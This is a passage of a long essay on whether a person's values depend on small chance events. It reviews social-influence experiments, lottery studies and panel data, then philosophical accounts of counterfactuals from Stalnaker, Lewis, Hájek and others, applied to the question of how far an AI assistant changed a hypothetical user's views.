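Learning error also makes lives harder to predict. Even if each of the 12,942 items had only two possible answers, there would be 2^12,942 possible childhoods, far more than the number of people who have ever lived. A model restricted to 1,000 items and their pairwise combinations would still require estimating 500,500 numbers from about two thousand children. So some of the unpredictability may come from the available data more than from the lives. *Large language models predict cognition and education* reports that essays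 written in childhood by people born in Britain in 1958 gave predictions about as good as, or better than, those from genetic data or expert assessment. A child's short essay evidently contains much information that survey answers don't.

Lundberg and colleagues draw no firm conclusions about other outcomes from this one task, but they expect that predictions based on long-running surveys will usually be poor. They say an outcome may be an exception if its earlier level predicts its later level well. Values in adulthood may well be such an outcome, so the contest is weak evidence about Ines at 40.

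### Running the same society several times

History happens only once, so nobody can see how often it would have gone differently. A few experiments get around this by starting the same social process several times in separate "worlds" that can't affect one another.

*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) reports an experiment with 48 songs by unknown bands. The 14,341 participants in the "Music Lab" could listen to songs, rate them and download them. Some chose without any information about other people. The rest were randomly assigned to one of eight worlds, where they could see how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. All eight worlds started with the same songs and no downloads.

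To measure unpredictability, the researchers averaged the difference in each song's share of downloads over all 28 pairs of worlds. They compared this with the differences between random halves of the group that chose independently, since any two groups of people will choose somewhat differently. Songs' shares varied more between the worlds with social information, and more still in a second experiment that listed the songs by popularity. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the others.

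This comes closer than anything else to observing a distribution of histories, because it gives eight outcomes from the same start instead of one outcome and a guess about the alternatives. Eight is still a small sample. If a song comes first in one of the eight worlds, a standard 95 per cent interval for its chance of coming first runs from below 1 per cent to about 53 per cent. The experiment also repeats a society rather than a person's life. Each participant visited only one world, so we can't observe what she would have downloaded in another, just as we can't observe Ines's other life.

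Political opinions are closer to values than downloads are. In *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization* (2019), Macy, Deri and colleagues recruited 4,581 American Democrats and Republicans for two experiments, each with ten worlds. Participants responded to statements on 20 issues, most of them unfamiliar, such as robot lawyers and a ban on cryptocurrencies, though a few touched on values such as obedience and group loyalty. In eight of the ten worlds, but not the other two, participants saw which party had so far been more likely to agree with each statement.

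In the first experiment, chance often determined which side a party took. For 13 of the 20 issues, Democrats were the more favourable party in at least one world and Republicans in at least one other. The party more likely to agree differed in 49 per cent of comparisons between pairs of influence worlds, about the rate expected by chance. The gap between the parties among the first ten people to respond predicted the gap among all later respondents, with a correlation of 0.67. Opinions in the worlds without influence predicted it less well, though the paper reports that correlation as 0.18 in one place and 0.43 in another.

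A party can change sides on an issue without most of its members changing their minds. When participants had social information, 62 per cent of responses matched the participant's own party, compared with 51 per cent without it. Suppose 62 per cent of Democrats agree with a statement in a world where their party leans towards it, and 38 per cent agree in a world where it leans against. At least 24 in every 100 Democrats would answer differently in the two worlds, but the other 76 might give the same answer in both. The experiment recorded each opinion only once and did not check whether participants still held it a month later.

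The second experiment offered a $100 prize for predicting which party would agree with each statement, and asked participants to think about the reasons first. This seems to have drawn their attention to the statements themselves. Social influence weakened, and opinion in the worlds without influence became a better predictor (0.69) than the responses of the first ten people (0.42).

### When early accidents last

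Some early leads do not last. Van de Rijt (2019), in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, reanalysed a series of earlier experiments, including the Music Lab, and found that in each one the better option was recovering from its bad start when the experiment ended. The psychologist Solomon Asch's studies of conformity fit this pattern. When everyone else in the room gave an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line, people went along with it 37 per cent of the time. This fell to 9 per cent when one other person gave the right answer, so in a chain of people answering one after another, the error would soon die out.

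Van de Rijt then ran a longer experiment with seven choices, mostly matters of taste, such as which of two pictures people liked more. In one version the less attractive option started with a false lead of about 110 votes to 10. Over 3,500 participants, the more attractive option overtook it every time.

Macy's worlds did not correct themselves, and Gelastopoulos, Analytis and colleagues (2026) explain the difference in *The marginal majority effect*. Suppose people choose one at a time between A and B, and B is slightly more appealing. Let d be B's advantage when the two are equally popular, and let M be the jump in A's chance of being chosen when A moves from just behind to just ahead. If M is larger than d, A can keep a lead it gained by luck.

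For example, with d = 0.1, people choose A 45 per cent of the time when the options are level. If M = 0.2, that rises to 55 per cent once A is slightly ahead, which can keep it ahead. The paper's formula gives A at least a 13 per cent chance of staying ahead for good in this case. If M = 0.05, the figure rises only to 47.5 per cent, and A loses its lead again.

They tested the rule on three experiments, including van de Rijt's and Macy's. The less appealing option finished ahead in at least one world for 28 of the 29 questions where M exceeded d, and for 5 of the 26 where it did not. In Macy's experiment the jump was large partly by design, because participants learned which party was ahead but not by how much. M was large for geometry questions that people found hard to judge for themselves, and smaller in matters of taste.

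If values behave in the same way, accidents should matter most when a person has no strong leaning of her own and can see which side her group is on. Ines is in roughly that position if she has never thought about how much she owes to strangers and joins a circle of friends, most of whom have recently taken one side. If she already has a firm view, d is large and a narrow majority won't move her far.

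### Lotteries that changed lives

The experiments so far either followed animals or used questions about things people may forget the same day. Two studies of real lotteries followed people through something important.

In December 1969 the United States government drew birth dates at random to set the order in which it would draft young men for the Vietnam War. *Caught in the Draft* (Erikson and Stoker 2011) used a survey of the high-school class of 1965, whose members were interviewed before and after the draw. It focused on men who had gone to college, many of whom were about to lose the student deferments that protected them from the draft. Men with low numbers, who were likely to be called, became more opposed to the war, more liberal and more likely to vote Democratic than men with high numbers. They were also more likely to abandon the party they had supported as teenagers. Military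 service did not explain the effect, so the threat of being called seems to have been enough. Interviews in the 1990s still showed traces of it.

In *Estimating the Impact of the Hajj* (2009), David Clingingsmith, Asim Khwaja and Michael Kremer studied a lottery that Pakistan used to allocate visas for the pilgrimage to Mecca. They compared more than 1,600 successful and unsuccessful applicants several months after the pilgrims had returned. Those who had gone prayed and fasted more, but relied less on local customs such as amulets. They were also more likely to believe in equality and harmony between ethnic groups, sects and religions, and more accepting of education and jobs for women. These convictions are fairly general, and some come close to Ines's question about strangers.

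In both cases the draw was a tiny physical event. If someone had stirred the container in Washington for another second, thousands of men would have had different numbers. But a government had decided beforehand that the result would have very large consequences. The lotteries show that a major change in circumstances can alter a person's values, sometimes for decades. They don't show that missing a train can do the same, which would require ordinary small events to produce shocks of this size fairly often, with no institution to magnify them.

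### Attitudes that return to where they were

Survey panels, which ask the same people the same questions every few years, suggest that values tend to be stable. Kevin Kiley and Stephen Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, compared two models of how attitudes change. In the *active updating* model, people change their minds in response to what they learn or experience, and the change lasts until something else moves them. In the *settled dispositions* model, each person has a stable baseline, formed fairly early in life. Their answers vary from one interview to the next but return to that baseline.

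Three interviews are enough to tell whether people update and stay changed or return to settled baselines. Suppose two women both answer 5 on a seven-point scale in the second interview, but one answered 2 in the first and the other answered 5. If people update and stay changed, the women should give similar answers in the third interview, because only their latest position matters. If people have settled baselines, the woman who started at 2 should tend to fall back, and her first answer should predict her third about as well as her second answer does.

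Kiley and Vaisey applied this test to 183 questions from the American General Social Survey, which interviewed each panel three times, two years apart, between 2006 and 2014. The results were mixed but fitted settled dispositions better. Most of the apparent change was temporary or due to measurement error. Lasting change was somewhat more common among younger people, and for public behaviour and beliefs about prominent issues than for private attitudes. If answers vary this much from one interview to the next, some of the difference that twin studies find between twins is probably also temporary or due to measurement error.

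Schwartz's broad values are stable in adulthood too. Taciano Milfont, Petar Milojev and Chris Sibley (2016), in *Values Stability and Change in Adulthood*, followed a large sample of New Zealand adults for three years and found that people largely kept their places relative to one another. Someone who cared about tradition more than most at the start generally still did at the end.

Values can be stable within one life and still vary greatly across the lives a person could have had, so stability doesn't show that small events hardly matter. Ines might hold the same view from 25 to 40 and still owe it to a conversation at 19. Once an issue had tipped in one of Macy's worlds, it tended to stay tipped, and a survey taken inside that world would have made the parties' alignment look deep-rooted. The panels are evidence against continuing sensitivity, though. If small everyday events regularly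 sent adults' values in new directions, their answers would drift further and further from their starting point, and for the most part they don't.

### From unpredictable to chaotic

None of this evidence shows that human values are chaotic, and the failure to predict lives is an especially poor reason to think so. Suppose a child's grades are the sum of 100 small, independent influences, each adding or subtracting the same amount. If researchers can measure only 19 of them, the best possible model has an R² of 0.19, the same as the R² achieved in the contest. But small differences don't grow in this process, because changing one influence changes the sum by a fixed amount, however much time passes.

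Chance can produce results that look like those of chaos. In the model that Gelastopoulos and colleagues use, each person makes a given choice with some probability, so two worlds that start out identical can end differently, which couldn't happen under chaos alone. The model fits the experiments well, but that doesn't show whether the participants' choices were truly random or depended on details nobody recorded.

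Showing that a process is chaotic as well as unpredictable would require evidence of a positive Lyapunov exponent, meaning that small initial differences grow exponentially. The fish study comes closest, since the differences between the fish did widen, but they did so gradually and the fish stayed in much the same order. The issues in Macy's study look more like threshold effects, since the first few responses mattered a great deal and later ones much less.

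### Which values, at what age, among whom

Opinions on new issues are the clearest case of sensitivity to small events. When people have not yet formed much of a view and can see where their group stands, a few early responses can decide which side a party takes. The effect on each member's opinion is smaller, and nobody has shown that it lasts.

The evidence on broad values, such as concern for others, is indirect. Identical twins from the same home differ a good deal, even after a reasonable allowance for measurement error, so genes and upbringing together don't fully determine these values. But twin studies can't separate the effects of small events from those of large ones. Religiosity and authoritarianism seem to depend more on the home than most other values do, so they may vary less between the lives someone from a given family could have led.

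Age probably matters more than the type of value. Lasting change is somewhat more common among the young, and the draft reached men in their early twenties whose politics may not yet have settled. By middle age, most people's answers return to a baseline after small disturbances. But a pilgrimage could still change some of the Pakistani applicants' convictions, even though many of them were well past their youth.

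For Ines, who starts using the assistant at 18, this suggests that small differences are most likely to matter in roughly the first ten years, especially if people around her are taking sides on a question that is new to her. A different conversation at 35 is less likely to change her score at 40, unless it leads to something as large as a new marriage or a new religion. If the rough figure of one in three for identical twins is close to right for her question, a second life from the same start would probably, but not certainly, leave her on the same side.

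## Is there a single fact about what she would have valued?

Suppose Ines has used the assistant since she was 18 and is at +1 at age 40. Her sister says, "If Ines had never had the assistant, she would have put her own community first." If the sister is right, the assistant moved Ines by 2 points. If Ines would have given strangers equal weight anyway, it moved her by 0. Each figure depends on a claim about the life she didn't lead, and philosophers disagree about whether either claim is true.

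Most philosophers approach the question through *possible worlds*. A possible world is a complete way things could have gone, and the actual world is the way they did go. On this approach, "if A had happened, C would have happened" is true if, among the worlds where A happens, C also happens in the ones most like ours. Alan Hájek argues against the approach in *Similarity accounts of counterfactuals*, but notes that philosophers agree on it unusually widely.

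### One closest world or several

Robert Stalnaker published his version in 1968. He started from Frank Ramsey's suggestion for judging a sentence of the form "if A, then C". You add A to your beliefs for the sake of argument, adjust the others only as far as consistency requires, and see whether you then believe C. Stalnaker turned this test for belief into a condition for truth. "If A had happened, C would have happened" is true if C holds in the *one* world that, among those where A holds, is most similar to the actual world.

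David Lewis's 1973 version allows for ties. The counterfactual is true if C holds in *all* the most similar worlds in which A holds.

Lewis's official wording is a little different because he thought that sometimes no world is the most similar to ours. For example, if we ask what would be true if someone of ordinary height were over 7 feet tall, a world where she is half an inch over is closer to ours than one where she is an inch over, a third of an inch is closer still, and the series never ends. So Lewis required only that some world with both A and C be more similar to ours than any world with A and without C. Hájek replies that this leads to a contradiction. For every whole number n, it would be true that she would be less than 1/n of an inch over 7 feet, but no height above 7 feet satisfies all of those conditions. The simpler wording avoids the problem by assuming that the series always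 ends.

The two accounts agree about Ines if she is at −1 in all the closest worlds where she has no assistant. They disagree if two worlds are tied for closest and she catches the train at 22 and ends up at −1 in one, but misses it, meets the woman from the refugee charity and ends up at +1 in the other. On Lewis's account the sister's claim is then false, because Ines is at +1 in one of the closest worlds. The opposite claim, that she would have given strangers equal weight, is false too. Stalnaker's original account doesn't allow ties, so exactly one of the two claims has to be true.

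Stalnaker accepts and Lewis rejects *conditional excluded middle*, the principle that either C would have happened if A had, or not-C would have happened if A had. Both accept the weaker claim that Ines would have had one score or the other without the assistant, since she has one or the other in every such world. Conditional excluded middle adds that there is a particular score she would have had.

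The usual test case involves the French composer Bizet and the Italian composer Verdi. If they had been compatriots, would both have been French, or both Italian? As *What If Bizet and Verdi had Been Compatriots?* explains, there seems to be no good reason to think that a world where both are French is closer to ours than one where both are Italian, or the reverse. Lewis concluded that it is false that both would have been French, and also false that both would have been Italian. Many people find this hard to accept, and Stefánsson (2017) points out in *Counterfactual Skepticism and Multidimensional Semantics* that Lewis himself admitted it sounds like a contradiction.

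Lewis had a reason to accept the awkwardness. He gave a seemingly natural definition of "C might have happened" as the denial of "not-C would have happened". *Talking about worlds* describes the problem with combining this definition with conditional excluded middle. Suppose that Ines might have been at −1. By the definition, it is false that she would have been at +1. By conditional excluded middle, she would therefore have been at −1. So whatever might have happened would have happened, which is absurd. To keep his definition, Lewis gave up conditional excluded middle. Stalnaker kept the principle by reading "might" as a statement about what the speaker can't rule out.

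### Where the indeterminacy comes from

The sister's claim could fail to have a settled answer for three different reasons, and they need different remedies.

One is that the antecedent can come true in many ways. Ines might have had no help at all, a human tutor or a rival company's product. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) illustrates the problem with an example from W. V. Quine. If Caesar had been in charge during the Korean War, would he have used the atom bomb or catapults? People discussing his brutality will say the bomb, and people discussing his choice of weapons may say catapults. Naming a baseline removes much of this looseness, but never all of it. "With a human tutor" leaves open which tutor, on which evenings, and whether Ines walked home afterwards or took the bus. This doesn't matter if her values don't depend on such details. If they do,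 a baseline as people ordinarily describe it will include some lives that end at −1 and others at +1.

Objective chance is a separate source of indeterminacy. In an example from Stalnaker, which Hájek quotes, someone runs off with a fair coin before Tweedledee and Tweedledum can toss it. One is sure it would have landed heads and the other is sure it would have landed tails, and Stalnaker saw little reason to say that one of them must be right. Adding detail to the antecedent doesn't help here. We could describe Ines's circumstances at 18 down to the last particle, and if her other life included a truly random draw, the description would still leave the result open. We would have to add the result itself, and then we would no longer be asking how the draw would have gone.

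Finally, people can agree on the antecedent and still have no way to say which worlds are closest. Suppose that Ines got the assistant because her university gave it to every new student. In some worlds where she doesn't have it, the university never bought it, so her friends don't have it either. In others, she alone turns it down because she is slightly more suspicious than the actual Ines. The ordinary meaning of "similar" doesn't determine whether the closest worlds are those that keep her character the same or those that keep her surroundings the same.

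Overall resemblance is in any case a poor guide to closeness, as Kit Fine showed in 1975. It seems true that if President Nixon had pressed the nuclear button, there would have been a holocaust. But there was no holocaust, so a world where he presses the button and the mechanism fails is much more like ours than a world where it works. If closeness meant overall resemblance, pressing the button would not have caused a holocaust.

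The same mistake would make AI systems look harmless. Ines is at +1, and a life without the assistant in which she gets there by some other route resembles her actual life more than one that ends at −1. If we judged by overall resemblance, we would tend to conclude that the assistant made no difference, and we would conclude the same about almost anything else that ever influenced anyone.

Lewis answered Fine in 1979 by ranking the things that make one world closer than another to the actual world. Avoiding large, widespread violations of the laws of nature matters most. Next comes maximizing the region of space and time in which a world matches the actual one *perfectly*, and then avoiding even small violations. Approximate resemblance counts for little or nothing. This ranking answers Fine's Nixon example, and it means that a life isn't closer to Ines's actual one just because it ends at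 the same score.

But it causes trouble when a counterfactual leaves the time of an event open. Hájek did not click his fingers at any time last year, counting the stroke of midnight on New Year's Eve as the year's last moment. On Lewis's ranking, if he had clicked them at some time that year, he would have done so exactly at midnight, because perfect match is greatest if the click comes as late as possible. A researcher could make the same mistake with Ines by asking what she would have valued if she had given up the assistant at some point before she turned 40. On Lewis's ranking, she would have given it up at the last possible moment, too late to change anything, so the apparent lack of effect would come entirely from the question's failure to specify a time.

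### True on every way of choosing

Stalnaker revised his account in 1981 to deal with ties and vagueness. Where nothing settles which world is closest, he allows any choice that respects whatever is settled about similarity. A claim is determinately true if it is true on every such choice, determinately false if it is false on every one, and indeterminate otherwise. Bas van Fraassen had developed this technique, called *supervaluation*, earlier for sentences containing names that refer to nothing.

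Suppose three worlds without the assistant tie for closest. In the first, Ines works in a bank and is at −1. In the second, she works for the refugee charity and is at +1. In the third, she teaches and is at −1. In all three, she is close to her family and does not emigrate.

| Claim about Ines without the assistant | Bank | Charity | School | Stalnaker (1981) | Lewis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) She would have put her community first | true | false | true | indeterminate | false |
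| (b) She would have given strangers equal weight | false | true | false | indeterminate | false |
| Either (a) or (b) | true | true | true | true | false |
| She would have been close to her family | true | true | true | true | true |
| She would have emigrated | false | false | false | false | false |

The third row shows why the method attracts people who accept conditional excluded middle. "Either (a) or (b)" is true whichever world we choose, so it is determinately true, although neither (a) nor (b) is determinately true. On Lewis's account (a) and (b) are both false, so "Either (a) or (b)" is false too.

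Under supervaluation, a claim is indeterminate if it is true in some of the tied worlds and false in others, whatever the proportions. Ines is at −1 in two of the three worlds, but this doesn't make the sister's claim two-thirds true. The claim would still be indeterminate if 99 more worlds at −1 joined the tie, because of the one world with the charity. Anyone who wants the proportions to matter needs to add probabilities to the account.

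### Hájek's argument

Hájek thinks that claims like the sister's are not indeterminate but false, and that most of the counterfactuals people use every day are false too. Hájek, in *Most Counterfactuals are False*, gives several arguments, and the best known goes like this when we apply it to Ines:

1. If Ines had not had the assistant, there would have been some chance that she did not put her community first.
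2. So if she had not had the assistant, she *might not* have put her community first.
3. "She might not have" and "she would have" cannot both be true.
4. So it is false that she would have put her community first.

Kocurek, in *Does Chance Undermine Would?*, names the two principles the argument relies on. "Chance Ensures Could" takes us from the first line to the second, and "Clash" is the third line. Both are hard to deny. Hájek supports Clash by inviting readers to say aloud that a coin might land tails if tossed and that it would land heads if tossed. The speaker sounds as if they are taking back what they just said.

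The clash between "might" and "would" is also why Hájek prefers "false" to "indeterminate". An untossed coin plainly might have landed tails if tossed. If that rules out "it would have landed heads", the heads claim is false, just as a car that is blue all over is definitely not green all over. The same reasoning makes "it would have landed tails" false, so Tweedledee and Tweedledum are both wrong.

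Hájek uses a biased coin and 100 million tosses to show that treating a high enough chance as sufficient for "would" leads to a contradiction. We can show the same thing with fewer people. Suppose that a chance above 0.95 is enough, and consider 1,000 users of the assistant, each of whom would independently have had a 0.99 chance of being at −1 if nobody had had it. Then each user would have been at −1, so all of them would have been. (Philosophers call this step *agglomeration*, and both Stalnaker and Lewis accept it.) But the chance of all 1,000 being at −1 is 0.99^1000, or about 0.00004. The chance that at least one would have been at +1 is therefore about 0.99996, which is also above 0.95, so it is also true that not all of them would have been at −1. If we set the threshold higher, we can get the same contradiction with more users.

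Reading "would" as shorthand for "would very probably" doesn't help either. *Should We Be Skeptics or Contextualists About Counterfactual Conditionals?*, a survey of the debate, repeats Hájek's example of a doctor who tells a patient, "If you were to take this pill, you would survive." The patient takes it and dies. His family has a much better case against this doctor than against one who said he would very probably survive.

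The first premise needs careful wording, because the argument above would otherwise make a trivial truth false. It is trivially true that if Ines had had no assistant and had ended up at −1, she would have ended up at −1. Yet even in that case there would have been a chance, when she was 18, that she would end up at +1, so the argument would count the claim as false. Kocurek noticed this kind of problem, and Schwarz, in *Kocurek on chance and would*, concludes that the premise should instead be about the actual chance of the outcome given the antecedent. Hájek's own positive account already has this form. It holds that "If A had happened, C would have happened" is true exactly when, shortly before the time of A, the chance of C given A was 1. The chance of Ines being at −1, given that she has no assistant and is at −1, is 1, so the trivial claim is true on this account. The sister's claim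 is still false, unless Ines was certain to end up at −1.

### Why sensitivity matters even without chance

Hájek argues that most counterfactuals would face this problem even if the world were deterministic, because their antecedents are too imprecise. "If I were to jump" covers an enormous number of exact starting states. The jumper comes down in nearly all of them, but in a few the molecules are arranged so that something bizarre happens, and the antecedent doesn't exclude those. Dorothy Edgington, whom Hájek quotes, made the same point about coins. Even if coin tossing is deterministic, a particular result follows only if you suppose exactly how the coin was tossed, not merely that it was.

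The jumper's bad outcomes are so rare that they matter little outside philosophy. If lives are sensitive to small events, Ines's case is different, because the antecedent leaves open ordinary details that could matter, such as whether she left home thirty seconds earlier. Describing the baseline in more detail would help little if values behaved like the Lorenz system, in which a far more precise starting point extends the forecast only slightly. Extra detail about Ines's first week at university would then settle little about her views at 40. If her values are not sensitive in this way, nearly all the lives that fit the antecedent end at the same score, and her case is more like the jumper's.

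Hájek doesn't want people to stop using counterfactuals in ordinary speech, but his reason may not cover the sister's claim about Ines. He thinks "If you had dropped the cup, it would have fallen" is strictly false but close enough to true to be harmless, like saying that France is hexagonal. How close a counterfactual is to the truth depends on how close the chance is to 1. The chance that the cup would have fallen is extremely close to 1, but the chance that Ines would have been at −1 without the assistant may not be. Identical twins who grew up together seem to end up on opposite sides of a question like hers roughly one time in three. If her chance of being at −1 were only about two-thirds, the sister's claim would not even be nearly true.

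### Does a chance always mean that something might have happened?

David Lewis denied the step from the first line of the argument to the second, at least for the most bizarre outcomes. He accepted that in a world with chance, luck could erase every trace of Nixon's pressing the button without breaking any law of nature. He called this a *quasi-miracle*, a coincidence so remarkable that the chance events look coordinated. A quasi-miracle makes a world less similar to ours, so it doesn't happen in the closest worlds, and we can ignore it when we ask what would have happened.

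Hájek has two main objections. First, what counts as remarkable seems to depend on what people find surprising, and it would be odd for the truth about Nixon to depend on that. Second, the proposal leads to the gambler's fallacy. If 20 heads in a row would be a quasi-miracle and 19 would not, then a fair coin that were to land heads on its first 19 tosses would land tails on the 20th. J. Robert G. Williams tried to improve on Lewis by replacing "remarkable" with a mathematical notion, so that worlds are less similar to ours if their chance events form patterns that are not random. This removes the dependence on human surprise, but Hájek points out that if nothing atypical would happen in any small region of the universe, then nothing atypical would happen anywhere, which would itself be very atypical.

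We can't defend the sister's claim by appealing to quasi-miracles. That appeal might exclude worlds in which a jumper vaporises, but missing a train and talking to a stranger on the platform is not remarkable at all, so worlds in which this happens remain among the closest.

Karen Lewis gives a more general reply, which builds on David Lewis's account of closeness but not on his theory of quasi-miracles. On her view, "if A had happened, C would have happened" is true if C holds in all the closest worlds where A holds, and closeness depends on relevance to the conversation as well as on similarity. When people talk casually about a parade, worlds where a spectator gets stuck behind a tall man are not relevant, so "if Sophie had gone, she would have seen the dancer" can be true. When someone mentions the tall man, those worlds become relevant and the same sentence is false. "She would have"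 and "she might not have" are never both true in the same conversation, so her view is consistent with Clash. On this view, the sceptic wrongly assumes that a bare chance makes "might not" true in every conversation.

The survey lists some difficulties. If someone calls a table flat and a friend objects that it is bumpy under a microscope, the speaker can reply that it is flat enough for a drink. There is no similar reply about Sophie. It sounds odd to say that "for our purposes" she would have seen the dancer, which suggests that speakers don't think they are using a standard that could shift. Alex Sandgren and Katie Steele also object that whether one thing depends on another shouldn't change with the topic of conversation. They prefer to put the context into the antecedent, so that the claim is about what would have happened if Sophie had gone in suitable circumstances. But suppose it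 turns out that Sophie did go, and saw nothing because of the tall man. Someone who had said she would have seen the dancer would admit to having been wrong, even though the claim was not wrong on Sandgren and Steele's reading.

The dependence on conversation would matter a lot if someone wanted to hold a company responsible. The sister could truthfully say over dinner that without the assistant, Ines would have put her community first. If the company's lawyer then mentioned trains, strangers and refugee charities, the same words would become false. The survey raises this worry about moral responsibility in general, and suggests that a contextualist might answer it by fixing rules for which possibilities count in such discussions, though someone would still have to specify those rules.

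### Can "would" be true when "might not" is?

Kocurek questions whether Clash gives Hájek the conclusion he needs. He distinguishes two standards for a good argument. The first requires that true premises guarantee a true conclusion. The second requires that *settled* premises, meaning those with a chance of 1, guarantee a settled conclusion. Clash fails the first standard because "she might not have" and "she would have" can both be true, just as it can be true that it will rain tomorrow while there is still a chance that it won't. Clash meets the second standard because the two can't both be settled. But then the argument shows only that "she would have put her community first" isn't settled, not that it is false.

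Claims about the future make this plausible. Few people would call "it will rain tomorrow" false today merely because the weather is not yet settled. Hájek sees a difference, because tomorrow's weather will settle the matter, whereas nothing ever settles how an untossed coin would have landed. Ines's other life is like the untossed coin because it will never happen. Kocurek accepts the difference but doubts that it explains why a chancy counterfactual has to be false. Kocurek's view also fits how people usually talk about such cases. If asked how likely it is that an untossed fair coin would have landed heads, most would say 50 per cent, which would be a strange answer if they knew the claim to be false.

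Stefánsson goes further and holds that there is a fact of the matter. He proposes that reality contains *counterfacts*, basic facts about what would have happened that do not follow from anything that actually happens. In his formal model, a complete description of reality consists of a pair of worlds for each supposition, the actual world and the world as it would have been if the supposition were true. Two such descriptions could agree on every event in Ines's actual life and still differ on whether she would have been at −1 without the assistant. If she is at −1 in the second world of the correct pair, the sister is right, even though there was a real chance of +1.

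This preserves conditional excluded middle and the natural thought that people can be ignorant of what would have happened. Stefánsson acknowledges that he has to reject the view, held by philosophers who follow David Lewis, that all truths depend on what actually happens. He also has to accept that there is a single fact about how each antecedent would have come true. In one of his examples, if a man called John didn't brag in a pub about a robbery, there is still a fact about exactly how he would have done it, whether by whispering to a friend or by shouting to the whole room. Likewise, there would be a fact about which tutor Ines would have had, and what the two of them would have talked about on a Tuesday in March.

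Hájek objects that counterfacts explain nothing, because nobody can say what they depend on. There would also have to be a vast number of them, one for every possible antecedent. And since each counterfact could have been different, there would presumably be further counterfacts about what it would have been instead, and so on without end. The proposal also does little to help anyone measure the assistant's effect. Stefánsson agrees that neither Tweedledee nor Tweedledum could have evidence for his answer about a fair coin, though he thinks evidence is possible in other cases. Evidence that Ines had a 70 per cent chance of being at −1 would make it reasonable to bet on −1, but no record of the actual world could show whether the bet had won.

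### Does the argument prove too much?

Before challenging any individual premise, David Boylan argues in *Counterfactual Skepticism is (Just) Skepticism* that anyone who accepts that chance undermines claims about what would have happened will also lose most of their knowledge of the future.

In one of Boylan's examples, someone leaves the office at 5 and goes home by one of two routes, each of which takes 30 minutes. She hasn't decided which, but she knows that she will be home at 5.30. So she also knows the weaker claim that either she won't take route A or she will be home at 5.30. Since she may yet take route A, this seems to be enough for her to know that if she takes it, she will be home at 5.30. But there is a small chance of a breakdown on route A. "If I take route A, I will be home at 5.30, but if I take it there is a chance that I won't be" sounds just as bad as the sentences that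 supported Hájek's argument. If a chance makes the "would" sentence false, it should make this one false too. In that case she doesn't know it, since nobody can know something false, and by the steps above she doesn't know that she will be home at 5.30 either.

Hájek could reject the parallel between "if she takes route A, she will" and "if she had taken it, she would have", but Boylan sees no good reason to treat the two conditionals differently. Giving up a large part of what people know about the future seems much worse than accepting that a chancy counterfactual can be true.

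Li, in *A Direct Argument from Counterfactual Skepticism to Future Skepticism*, tries to reach the same conclusion with fewer assumptions. Suppose someone knows that a match will light, although there is a chance that it won't. What she knows is true, so the match will light and there is a chance that it won't. Li uses this conjunction as the antecedent of a counterfactual. If the match were to light and there were a chance that it wouldn't, then trivially it would light. But there would also be a chance that it wouldn't, so on Hájek's principle it is false that it would light. Li concludes that nobody can know that a match will light when there is a chance that it won't. Schwarz reworded the first premise because of cases like this, and the rewording blocks Li's argument, because the chance that the match lights, given that it lights, is 1. Boylan's argument doesn't depend on an antecedent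 of this kind, so it is the more serious of the two.

Even if Boylan is right, the argument does little to help the sister, because it protects claims about things people know, such as that a dropped plate will smash or that a commuter will be home on time. In 1990, say, nobody could have known how a particular 18-year-old would feel about strangers at 40, and supposing that she never had an assistant doesn't make this any easier to know.

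### What each view implies for Ines

Suppose that the ordinary facts leave both scores open in the life without the assistant, because of chance, an imprecise baseline, or both. The positions then give these answers:

| Position | "She would have put her community first" | How far the assistant moved her |
|---|---|---|
| Hájek; David Lewis, if the closest worlds tie | False, and so is the opposite claim | Neither "2 points" nor "0 points" is true |
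| Stalnaker (1981); Kocurek | Unsettled | Either 0 or 2 points, but not settled which |
| Stefánsson | True or false, but nobody could check | Exactly 0 or exactly 2 points, unknown |
| Karen Lewis | True in conversations that ignore the lives ending at +1, and false in others | 2 points in the first kind of conversation |

On all of these views, better data could not show that the assistant moved Ines by exactly 2 points. Stefánsson thinks there is a correct figure, but it depends on a fact that nothing that actually happens could reveal. On Karen Lewis's view, the sister can truthfully state a figure as long as nobody raises the possibilities that researchers would most want to study.

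If Ines was almost certain to end up at −1 without the assistant, the disagreement hardly matters in practice. Hájek would call the sister's claim very nearly true, Kocurek would call it very nearly settled, and Stefánsson could be almost certain of it. The views differ most about people whose lives could easily have gone either way, and these may also be the people an assistant is most likely to influence.

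A judgment about cause is easier to defend than a figure in points. If "the assistant caused her to give strangers equal weight" requires that she would not have done so otherwise, Hájek has to call it false. But David Lewis had already revised his theory of causation in 1986 to allow for chance. Under the revised theory, it is enough that the effect would have been much less likely without the cause. Hájek accepts that statements about how likely something would have been can be true. If Ines's chance of being at +1, as things stood just before she first used the assistant, was 0.7 with it and 0.4 without it, then it is true that she would have had a 0.4 chance without it, even if there is no truth about which score she would have had.

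## Which chance events stay the same in the other life?

Suppose that just before Ines first used the assistant, her chance of being at +1 without it was 0.4. That figure leaves out everything that happened afterwards, much of which had nothing to do with the assistant. If those unrelated events would also have happened in her other life, taking them into account might give a more definite answer about how that life would have gone.

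### "Would" as a chance

Some philosophers measure the support for "if A had happened, C would have happened" by the chance of C given A just before it was settled whether A would happen. Dorothy Edgington (2008), in *Counterfactuals*, describes a doctor who is about 90 per cent sure that Fred will be cured if he has an operation. Fred declines. The doctor has learned nothing new, and now thinks it about 90 per cent likely that Fred would have been cured. On David Lewis's account, the doctor should call it definitely false that Fred would have been cured, since the operation fails in some of the closest possible worlds. It would be odd if Fred's refusal could turn 90 per cent confidence into certainty that the claim is false.

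Edgington concludes that counterfactuals are neither true nor false, only more or less probable. Like her point about coin tosses, this applies even in a world without chance, because most antecedents don't specify exactly how they would have come about.

Often nobody knows what the chance was. Brian Skyrms proposed averaging over the possibilities, a formula that Leitgeb (2012), in *A Probabilistic Semantics for Counterfactuals. Part A*, sets out:

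support = sum over situations w of (confidence that w is actual) × (chance of C given A in w)

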